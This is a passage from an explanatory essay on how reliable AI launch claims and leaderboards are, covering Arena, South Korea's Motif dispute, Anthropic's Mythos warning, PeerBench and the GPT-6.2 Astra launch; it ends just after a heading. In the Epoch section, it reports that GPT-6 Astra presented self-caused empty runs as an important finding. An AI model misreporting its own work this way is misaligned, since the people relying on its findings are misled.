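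### Has trust in rankings actually fallen?

People often say that repeated overstatement has lowered trust in rankings. Wohnig and colleagues write that selective reporting fuels hype and that the resulting confusion "erodes public confidence". They give good evidence that benchmarks have flaws, but they don't measure that confidence. They also propose a new testing system, PeerBench, so they have an interest in showing that existing systems have failed.

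The large yearly surveys of developers aren't about rankings, so they don't settle the question. A count of how often launch posts cite each leaderboard would help, especially if it began before the Llama 4 dispute, but the count by Baack and colleagues covers only releases from 2025. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cited their Arena ranks in launch announcements, but it gave no numbers, so it doesn't show whether the practice was becoming more or less common.

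Financial markets could provide a test, since investors who were losing trust in launch claims would react less and less to them. But these reactions are hard to measure. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when it launched GPT-5, and Google's share price depends on much more than Gemini. News also leaks before launches, so the price may have moved already.

Several prediction markets on which company will have the best AI model have used Arena's leaderboard to decide the winner. Traders in these markets have to forecast the leaderboard even if they consider it worthless, so a large price movement after a launch shows only that they expect the ranking to change, not that they trust it.

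No published study seems to isolate the effect of repeated overstatement on trust in rankings. In a fairly cheap experiment, researchers could show some people a developer's record of confirmed claims and others a record with several overstated ones, then ask both groups how far they trust the developer's new launch table, a rival's table and an independent leaderboard. This would also show whether distrust of one company spreads to other sources. For now, the evidence is mostly about what people do, and Arena provides more of it than any other leaderboard.

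### What does Arena's growth show?

Arena grew rapidly after the dispute of April 2025. Bort (2026), in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, reported that investors had valued the company at $600 million in May 2025 and at $1.7 billion in January 2026. By October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), the valuation was $3.1 billion. The audience figures below are Arena's own:

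| Date | People using or visiting Arena each month | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | | No paid product yet | $600 million |
| September 2025 | Over 3 million users | Paid product launched | |
| January 2026 | Over 5 million users | Over $30 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | Over 10 million visitors | $100 million | |
| October 2026 | "Tens of millions" of visitors | Over $100 million | $3.1 billion |

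These figures suggest that the dispute did not drive people away. Developers also kept sending unreleased models to Arena. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) mentions that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site under the name "summit". If the dispute had destroyed confidence in Arena, at least one of these measures should have declined.

These figures are much weaker evidence that people trust the ranking. The $600 million valuation came a few weeks after *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and there is no valuation from before the dispute to compare it with. The traffic figures begin too late to show whether visits fell in May 2025, and "users" and "visitors" may not mean the same thing.

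People also visit Arena because it lets them use expensive models for free. When Scale AI launched a similar site in September 2025, one of its product managers told Bloomberg, in *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), that contributors saw free access as a perk, since the models would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month. That same month, LMArena reported over 2 million votes a month from over 3 million users, or less than one vote per user. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos counted 82 million votes and 700 million conversations by June 2026, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most people are apparently just using the site as a chatbot most of the time.

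Arena's revenue doesn't measure trust in its public ranking either. Its paid service, AI Evaluations, gives companies detailed feedback on how people respond to their models. According to The Next Web, chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as firms that pay people to label training data. A developer could think the leaderboard is misleading and still buy this feedback, because knowing what millions of people like helps it make a popular product.

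Investors seem to have been following Arena's sales. Between January and October 2026 its valuation rose by about 80% while its annualised revenue more than tripled, so the ratio of valuation to revenue fell from about 57 to at most 31. That is normal for a growing company and doesn't show that investors lost confidence, but it makes it hard to take the higher valuation as a sign that they trust the rankings. The revenue also may not last. The annualised figure is a recent month's income multiplied by twelve, and Arena's customers pay for what they use, so they could stop at any time.

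Developers' advertising is a little more informative, because citing a rank shows that they expect some of their audience to care about it. But citing a good result takes almost no effort, so a company in first place gains by mentioning it even if only one reader in ten takes Arena seriously. A company in 15th place will leave its rank out whatever it thinks of the method.

People may care about a ranking mainly because others do. Journalists look at Arena because companies cite it, which in turn gives companies a reason to cite it. Willison wrote in April 2025 that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores, which gives even sceptical employees and investors a reason to check them. Arena also has few competitors, so people who want a different public vote have little choice. The Next Web wrote that Arena had no direct rival left after the startup Yupp, which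 had raised $33 million, closed in March 2026, though this overlooks Scale's site, unless that had closed too.

If customers trust the ranking, a model that takes first place should gain users from otherwise similar models just below it, whereas if they only watch the ranking, visits and headlines could keep growing while it influences their choices less. Companies that sell access to many developers' models could test this by measuring how usage changed after models swapped ranks in 2024 and comparing that with 2026. Without such data, the growth figures are equally compatible with rising trust and with pragmatic scepticism.

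### Arena sells evaluations to companies it ranks

When LMArena became a company in spring 2025, it wrote that it hadn't fully worked out a business model but knew that AI companies wanted "neutral and reliable evaluation services". It began selling evaluations that September. In a press release the following January, it named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with and said its revenue came from AI labs and other businesses. TechCrunch later published an interview with the founders under the headline *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*.

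LMArena promised in September 2025 to evaluate every model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", keep important datasets public, and offer flexible prices to non-profit organisations and developers of open-weight models. Arena has a strong reason to keep these promises. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, written for investors, argues that the business works only if buyers believe that nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard. In Sobel's terms, Arena's reputation is its main asset, and selling first place would destroy that reputation if anyone found out.

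That argument is less reassuring when misconduct is hard to detect, as with Benabou and Laroque's insiders. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive to protect their reputations. Wohnig and colleagues cite Moody's as an example of the credible oversight AI lacks. But companies pay Moody's to rate their bonds, and it gave its highest grade to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2007–08 financial crisis. Investors kept using its ratings even after they had good reason to doubt them, partly because contracts and regulations referred to the ratings.

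Arena could favour its customers without changing any votes. It decides which new categories to rank, how often each model appears and when to retire it, and most of these decisions have several defensible answers. Paying customers could also gain an advantage even if the count is neutral. AI Evaluations draws on the same community that votes on the leaderboard, so a developer that buys it learns more about what those voters like and can adjust its next model to suit them. Promising to use one method for everyone doesn't remove this advantage, although the flexible prices may reduce it.

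There is no good evidence that payments have influenced the rankings. In January 2026 the top three models on Arena came from Google and xAI, two of the three customers named in that day's press release, but these are also among the few companies whose models could plausibly have ranked that high without paying. In March, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic's Claude led the rankings by legal and medical experts, although the press release hadn't named Anthropic. In October Arena introduced a ranking of how well models stick to what users want. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) ("Nearly doubled in just 10 months: AI model evaluation platform Arena's valuation rises to $3.1 billion") reported that several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth. Either side could find support by choosing among these results, and Anthropic may also be a customer, because the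 press release didn't list them all.

Arena could make the question easier to answer by publishing which developers pay it, since when, and roughly how much. Outsiders could then check whether, after a company becomes a customer, its models rise on Arena but not on rankings it doesn't pay for. Such a rise could still have an innocent cause, because customers buy the feedback to make models that people prefer.

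## What does it cost to believe a false claim or dismiss a true one?

Sceptics can be wrong too. People who act on a false claim waste money or effort, while people who ignore a true one miss a benefit or fail to prepare for a danger. Let F be the cost of acting on a claim that turns out false, and M the cost of ignoring one that turns out true. If p is the probability that the claim is true, acting on it is the better choice when

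p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a small firm would waste eight days of work by moving its software to a new model that was no better than the old one. If the new model really was better, the firm would lose four days' worth of benefit by not moving. It should move only if the claim is more than 67% likely to be true. That means it should act on a claim from the imaginary careful developer, whose announced advances are real 68% of the time, just above the threshold, but not on one from the overstating developer, whose advances are real 32% of the time.

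Frequent releases make switching to a better model harder to justify, because the buyer has less time to recover the cost before the next one arrives. Buyers mostly bear the consequences of their own mistakes, but governments and security teams make decisions that affect other people, and the consequences of their mistakes can be very different.

### South Korea's national AI contest

In 2026 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to help decide which companies' models to support. Its Independent AI Foundation Model project eliminates teams in rounds. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports that each team surviving the second round would get about 1,000 advanced AI chips, at a leasing cost of about 40 billion won.

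The four teams in that round were SK Telecom and LG AI Research, which belong to large corporate groups, and two startups, Upstage and Motif Technologies. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif, which had about 30 employees. Motif scored 47 on the index, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG.

The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. The ministry at first withheld most of the scores, but released them all on 27 August, after Motif filed an objection and the other teams agreed. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gave the results:

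| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Government agency's benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
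| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif complained that the formula had shrunk its lead. The ministry divided each index score by four, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to about 4 points. Even so, the gap between the best and worst teams was larger on the index than on any other part of the evaluation.

The choice of formula still determined which team was eliminated. If the ministry had given the top index score the full 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have finished with 78.9 points and LG with 77.6, so LG would have been last. Neither formula is obviously right. The ministry said it had settled the criteria with the teams in advance and that nobody had objected to the final version.

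### Had Motif tuned its model for the index?

In July, the American data company AfterQuery reportedly offered to raise the teams' benchmark scores. On LinkedIn, it later called itself the "sole data partner" for Motif 3, as 서 (2026) reported in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"* ("Eliminated Motif's chief denies 'benchmaxxing': 'we worked together to improve agents'"). AfterQuery also advertised Motif 3's results on several tests, two of which were then part of the index. Motif's chief executive replied that Motif had bought varied practice tasks to make the model a better agent, and that the model's scores rose because its abilities improved.

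The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, which means learning a test so narrowly that the skill doesn't carry over to other tasks. The vice minister told reporters that the ministry therefore left the accusation out of its scoring (Kim, 2026, *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination*).

This answer doesn't fully clear Motif. Industry critics pointed out that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, which can't show what data the model was trained on, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"* ("Ministry considers changes to third evaluation after 'benchmaxxing' dispute"). A model trained on tasks resembling the test, but not on the test itself, would probably pass a check for memorisation.

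But tuning for one test couldn't plausibly have produced the whole lead. AfterQuery had advertised Motif 3's score on a banking test that made up 14% of the index. Motif led Upstage by 10 index points, and to gain all of them from that test, it would have needed to improve its score there by 71 percentage points. In an interview by 장 (2026), *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"* ("AA founder George Cameron, in Korea: index revision unrelated to Motif's elimination"), the Artificial Analysis co-founder also argued that the index is hard to game because it uses ten different tests. His argument is weaker against a company that sells practice data for several of the tests.

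Motif's low user ratings don't settle the question either. Members of the public gave its model an average of 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for LG's. Its high index score may not have carried over to ordinary use, but the ratings may also reflect a famous name or a better website. The testers knew which company had made each model, and the startup heads tried the models through websites that the teams had supplied.

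Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG overall and 4.8 points behind in the two user tests. If names and websites accounted for more than two thirds of the 4.8-point gap, Motif would have survived a blind test of the models alone.

### What the ministry risked

If Motif's score came from tuning, choosing Motif would have meant spending about 40 billion won of public money on a model less useful than it looked. If the score was sound, the ministry dropped its strongest team. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) took the second view, calling Motif 3 the best open-source model from outside China. The evidence is too weak to show whether the ministry made a mistake. Taxpayers and the Korean organisations meant to use the models would bear most of the harm from either mistake.

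The ministry spread the points over several tests to avoid relying too much on one number. Giving an index more weight would also give companies more reason to tune their models for it. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed using such an index only as a pass mark or with a weight of 20–30%, because otherwise the national budget would be "optimised" for a foreign leaderboard. The ministry's 25% was already within that range. 서 (2026) reports Lee's proposal, along with other advice, in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* ("How should the third evaluation work? Experts suggest more varied benchmarks and clearer usability criteria").

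Seventeen days after the elimination, and one day after GPT-6 Astra tied with its predecessor, Artificial Analysis replaced the version of the index that the ministry had used. By October, it had dropped three tests on which Motif had done relatively well. A team could therefore win or lose months of public support because of tests that the index's publisher was about to drop.

The government dismissed Motif's objection on 10 September without giving reasons, and Motif said it would not enter the third round, according to Kim (2026), in *Despite Issuing a 6-Page Statement… The Government's Response*. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had already questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months. In November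 the ministry and the remaining teams were discussing whether to hide company and model names from testers, according to 김 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* ("Third evaluation may hide developers' names"). Hiding the names would address one of Motif's complaints, but the change would come too late to help the company.

### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

Dismissing a true claim can do more harm when the claim is a warning. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave access to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits.

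Some people thought this was marketing. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who said it "smells overhyped" because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Marcus was less dismissive and argued that AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm.

A warning like this is hard to interpret because a company could make the same announcement whether it sincerely feared its model or wanted attention. The restriction also prevents most of the people who could check the claim from testing the model. Giving up sales normally suggests sincerity, since a company that was only boasting would want to sell the model. It is weaker evidence here because the publicity helps Anthropic sell its other models, and the credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value.

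Later events may not settle the argument either. If defenders believe the warning and fix the flaws in time, nothing terrible happens, and the warning looks exaggerated.

Tests by outsiders are better evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was "a step up over previous frontier models", with a significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps. But Quinn reported that AISI couldn't determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, so the results supported Anthropic's claim of a large advance better than they supported the most alarming conclusions people drew from that claim.

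### Better at exploiting flaws, perhaps not at finding them

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It considered two easily confused skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and exploiting a known flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

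Epoch called this an unambiguous jump, which seems right compared with the trend, although its size is uncertain. The review wasn't wholly independent of Anthropic, because Anthropic made one of the benchmarks that contributed most to the result. But Mythos also made big gains on AISI's simulated attacks and on two public benchmarks of exploiting real flaws.

The review also explained why some careful people had seen no jump. They had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about equally good. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated.

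The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, so this is only partial evidence against the claims made for Mythos.

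Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, widely audited software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier tools. But those tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find.

Epoch concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too. It thought Mythos's practical advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. The curl results don't fit this view well, although the maintainers said there were few false alarms.

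People who dismissed Anthropic's whole claim as hype were wrong about exploitation. Treating every newly reported flaw as proof of a leap in ability also went beyond the evidence. Doubt was reasonable at the time. Even Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who had been accused of alarmism, was "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* on whether people had overstated Mythos's abilities.

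That much doubt wouldn't have justified doing nothing. Suppose urgent repairs would cost a company $1 million if the warning were false, and ignoring a true warning would cost $19 million. The company should act if the warning is more than 5% likely to be true, so even a warning from a developer that is right only 32% of the time would justify the repairs. If the company wrongly did nothing, much of the harm would fall on the users whose data it holds, and they have no say in the decision.

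The drawback of the low threshold is that companies can make people act on weak warnings. Security staff have limited time, and repairs prompted by an exaggerated threat may delay more useful ones. But much of the work that believers did early would soon have been necessary anyway. If Mythos was 7 months ahead of the trend, ordinary progress would have produced a similar model by about November 2026. Those who dismissed the warning mainly lost time to prepare.

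### Sceptical findings go out of date too

The people who compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos were right about the model they had results for, but their conclusion soon stopped being useful. The same thing happens to published research. Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models and published the results in November 2026. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) reports that most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker within 15 months of being published.

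For both small open-weight models and large frontier ones, Queen and Zou tracked how each result changed with release date, which shows whether a problem faded as models improved. One case study was about invented references, a well-known fault whose rate was at or near zero in the best models.

Their figure doesn't mean that most of the original studies were wrong, because a study can be accurate about the models it tested and still mislead people about newer ones. "Most" also includes findings that shrank but didn't disappear, and a weaker fault may still matter.

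Widely cited findings may also go out of date faster than others. Striking results attract citations, and some would shrink on any retest because they were partly luck, like top leaderboard scores. Developers have a strong reason to fix their most famous faults. A less embarrassing weakness might last much longer, so the 15-month figure shouldn't be applied to every finding.

Slow publication makes the problem worse. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old, or almost 16 months, when the publication appeared online. Someone who reads such a publication a year later learns about a model more than two years old. In 2024, the median was 504 days for journal articles but 226 for preprints, which researchers post before peer review.

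The share of the publications that tested models at least a year old rose from 15.8% in 2023 to 76.1% in 2024, and was 68.7% in 2026. The increase since 2023 exaggerates how much slower research has become, because few of the chatbots people wanted to study in 2023 had existed for a year.

Turner gives the example of an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One*, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The AI in the study was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The paper acknowledged this limitation, but a lecturer who read only the conclusion might set an exam that newer models could easily pass, which would be unfair to students who didn't use AI.

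A finding about older models may still hold for newer ones. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) mentions research on models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku suggesting that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. Newer models' better scores on other tasks don't show that the problem has been fixed. If it remains and people dismiss the finding just because the tested models are old, patients will be harmed.

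Researchers risk both errors when they choose a baseline, the existing model they compare their own method with. If they believe every launch claim, they spend time and money rerunning experiments on models that may be no better, but if they ignore new models, they may announce an advance when they have only beaten an obsolete one. Turner criticises a paper on OpenScholar, a system for summarising scientific literature, for comparing the system's rate of false citations with that of GPT-4o, which he calls "long-dead".

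Developers also withdraw old models, so later researchers may be unable to repeat a comparison. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. In 2.9%, the developer had already retired it when the paper came out. If a comparison that can't be repeated was wrong, other researchers may build on it without being able to find the mistake.

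Reiter (2026) argues in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* that tables ranking models are likely to be obsolete by the time anyone reads them. He recommends looking for behaviour that many models share, because a common weakness is less likely to be a quirk of one product. Such findings should stay useful longer than a ranking, but a shared weakness can also disappear if several developers fix it.

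## How can a launch claim be checked?

Few readers can rerun a launch test, because the questions may be secret and a single run can cost tens of thousands of dollars. They depend instead on safeguards that developers and testers put in place, each of which prevents only some kinds of misleading scores.

### Secret questions

A model can do well on a public test because its training data included the answers. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4 filled in hidden answers from MMLU 57% of the time, well above chance. Unpublished questions make this kind of memorising much harder.

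Even when testers keep their questions private, they usually have to send them to the developer's servers, where the model runs. A developer that keeps those requests has the questions after one run. Testers can replace the questions regularly, but then scores from different months come from different tests.

Secret questions can also be unfair. Wohnig and colleagues point out that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five models had failed. Suppose models A and B each solve half of all possible questions, independently, and a tester keeps only those that A fails. A will score 0% and B about 50%, although they are equally good. A new model can therefore look like a large advance over older ones only because the testers used the older ones to pick the questions.

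In *Benchmarking is Broken*, published in October 2025, Wohnig and colleagues proposed a stricter system called PeerBench, modelled on supervised exams such as the SAT:

1. A network of reviewers writes new questions and keeps them secret.
2. Before the test, the reviewers publish a hash of the questions and answers. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and anyone who edits the file changes the code.
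3. Every model takes the test in the same sealed environment, which records all inputs and outputs.
4. The reviewers reveal a random selection of the questions. Other people check them against the hashes and look for earlier copies online.
5. In each round, the reviewers retire some of the questions and write new ones. They disqualify anyone they prove to have leaked or used the answers.

The random check can work well even with a small sample. If 20 of 200 questions had already appeared online, revealing 20 at random would expose at least one of them about 89% of the time. But the hashes prove only that nobody changed the test, not that its questions are good.

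The sealed environment is the hardest part to achieve. The developer of a closed model would have to put a copy on somebody else's computers, or the questions would have to leave the environment. ARC Prize's annual competition avoids this problem because its winning entries can run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. The winning teams publish their programs, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their leading models.

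PeerBench had a working prototype when the paper came out, but it hasn't become a normal part of launches. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists nine benchmarks that OpenAI graphed for its launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, 13 months after the paper, and PeerBench isn't among them. Testers have separately adopted some of the same ideas, such as keeping questions private and replacing them regularly.

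### Outside testers and equal settings

An outside tester prevents the developer from choosing the best of several runs or submitting a special version, as Meta did on Arena. But the tester has to use the model that customers get, which is hard to guarantee on launch day. Artificial Analysis published results for GPT-6.2 Astra on the day of its release, so it almost certainly had early access. Testers who need such access have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. They could check whether they were given the same model as customers by repeating part of the test later from an ordinary customer account.

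Using the same settings for every model prevents mismatched comparisons like the one in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra. But someone still has to choose those settings, and the choice can be disputed, as it was with ARC Prize's adapter. A setting such as "maximum effort" also doesn't mean the same amount of computation at two companies. Testers can address this by giving every model the same budget per task or by publishing scores at several budgets.

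### Margins of error and costs

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 70%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 9 points on a test of 100 questions and 3 points on a test of 1,000. Printing the margin would stop readers from treating a one-point lead on a small test as proof that a model is better. The margin accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen, so a score inflated by leaked questions can still have a very small margin.

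Costs matter because models differ far more in price than in ability. On one set of 91 office tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about $0.04 per task on average, while Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Fable 5 performed best but fully solved only 3% of the tasks.

The cost of running a model doesn't include the cost of fixing its mistakes. Suppose one model costs $4 per task and solves 70% of tasks, while another costs $31 per task and solves 80%. If each failure takes $50 of staff time to fix, the total cost per task averages $19 for the first model and $41 for the second. If each failure costs $500, the averages are $154 and $131, so the second model costs less overall.

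### Naming the tests and the funders

A developer that names its benchmarks before testing can't drop the ones its model does badly on. If two models are equally good, each has a one in eight chance of leading on all three benchmarks named in advance.

Registering tests in advance doesn't help if the developer has already run them privately, or if it registers only tests that suit its model. It would work best with an outside tester whose questions the developer has never seen. Medical researchers register trials in advance for similar reasons, but partly because journals and regulators require it. Nobody can require an AI company to do the same for a blog post.

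Disclosing who paid for a benchmark lets readers allow for a conflict of interest. They couldn't do this when Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, because the funder wasn't disclosed. Such conflicts are common because testers and developers often work together. A week before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis announced that it had launched a benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it also ranks. That is good disclosure, but readers can tell whether the benchmark favours Google's models only by looking at its questions or at results on similar tests.

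### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

An employer can also give models some of its own work and grade the results as it would grade an employee's. Epoch AI has done this with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round published in October, in which staff marked each piece of work against a list of requirements. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%.

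*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on the day of GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, tested six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A model that scores 82% on individual requirements can still fail most tasks that combine several of them. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65%, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time.

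The graded work also shows how models fail, which an index can't. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An employer would worry more about that mistake than about a wrong answer on a science exam, because somebody might have published the finding. In November, models preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to check their own work may not help much.

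Fable's 17-point lead is uncertain because the October test covered only five categories of task. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across categories, the average over five would have a standard error of about 11 points, and a 17-point lead could easily be partly luck. With 40 categories, the standard error would be about 4 points.

Human graders can notice a cluttered chart that an automatic test would accept, but they may disagree with each other. They may also have favourites, so the grading should be blind. Outsiders can't exactly repeat the judgement of Epoch's staff. Epoch does paid work for OpenAI, but any resulting bias would presumably have helped GPT-6.2 Astra.

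The choice of tasks affects the scores too. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. That makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it lowers the average score and hides some progress.

Epoch is also only one employer, and an unusual one because it researches AI. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers a wider range of work, including architecture, video and web apps. Human judges compare a model's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best model when the test began. So models may be improving quickly even if they fail at most professional work. A law firm or an animation studio would learn more from grading a model's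 work on 20 of its own tasks than from either test.

### GPT-6.2 Astra on launch day

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "a new standard for professional work" and said that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called Astra the best model in the world for scientists.

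OpenAI noted that Fable's result on Agents' Last Exam left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. Nine tasks could change a score by up to 9 points on a test of 100 tasks but by less than 1 point on a test of 1,000, so a reader would need to look up how many tasks the exam has. The 5% figure is also less impressive than it sounds because, as Mowshowitz noted, OpenAI compared Astra with Fable at its highest and most expensive setting, which few customers need.

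ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter, the first perfect score on the benchmark, and 70.3% with the standard harness. The previous Astra had scored 99.9% and 62.7%, so only the standard score had room to improve much, and it rose by 7.6 points. Astra was also behind Fable 5.2 on the standard harness, where Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported the day before in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

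Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Astra 5 points above its predecessor and second only to Fable 5.2. These were the main comparisons available at or soon after launch:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 70.3% | 79% |
| Intelligence Index, with Fable one step below its highest effort | 62 | 62 |
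| Epoch Capabilities Index | About level | About level |
| Epoch's own work, graded by hand | 65% | 82% |
| Interactive 3D scenes, rated by people | 1318 | 1271 |
| Simulated robotics | 79 | 75 |

The claim about science was partly right. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra came first on scientific work at the command line but second to Fable on physics reasoning. It was no better than its predecessor as a coding agent, and its hallucination rate was 59%.

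The claim of lower cost held up better. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models offered the best score at most price levels. But OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra ran at "less than a third of the cost" of GPT-6 Astra applied to particular benchmarks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) ("GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but users point out faults") gives the newer model's cost on the Intelligence Index as $4 per task, about two thirds of GPT-6 Astra's $6.24.

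Early users were much harsher. The programmer Theo Browne called it OpenAI's worst model release ever, and Matt Shumer, who had announced Reflection 70B, found it basically unusable. Both comments appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批"史上最差"，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) ("OpenAI's flop: GPT-6.2 Astra called 'worst ever', employees drop it overnight"). Browne had tried using it to rewrite TypeScript's tools in Rust, an enormous project, and it reportedly made no progress in seven days. But he also praised its code reviews, its use of computers and its work on 3D and games, which fits the outside test of 3D scenes.

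The headline about employees may have an ordinary explanation. OpenAI said many of its staff used the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol by default. Sam Altman also admitted on launch day that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

On launch day, a careful reader could conclude that Astra was one of the two or three best models and good value for its ability, but not that it was better than Fable 5.2 or that a programmer who already used GPT-6 Astra should switch.

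### After a week, and after a month

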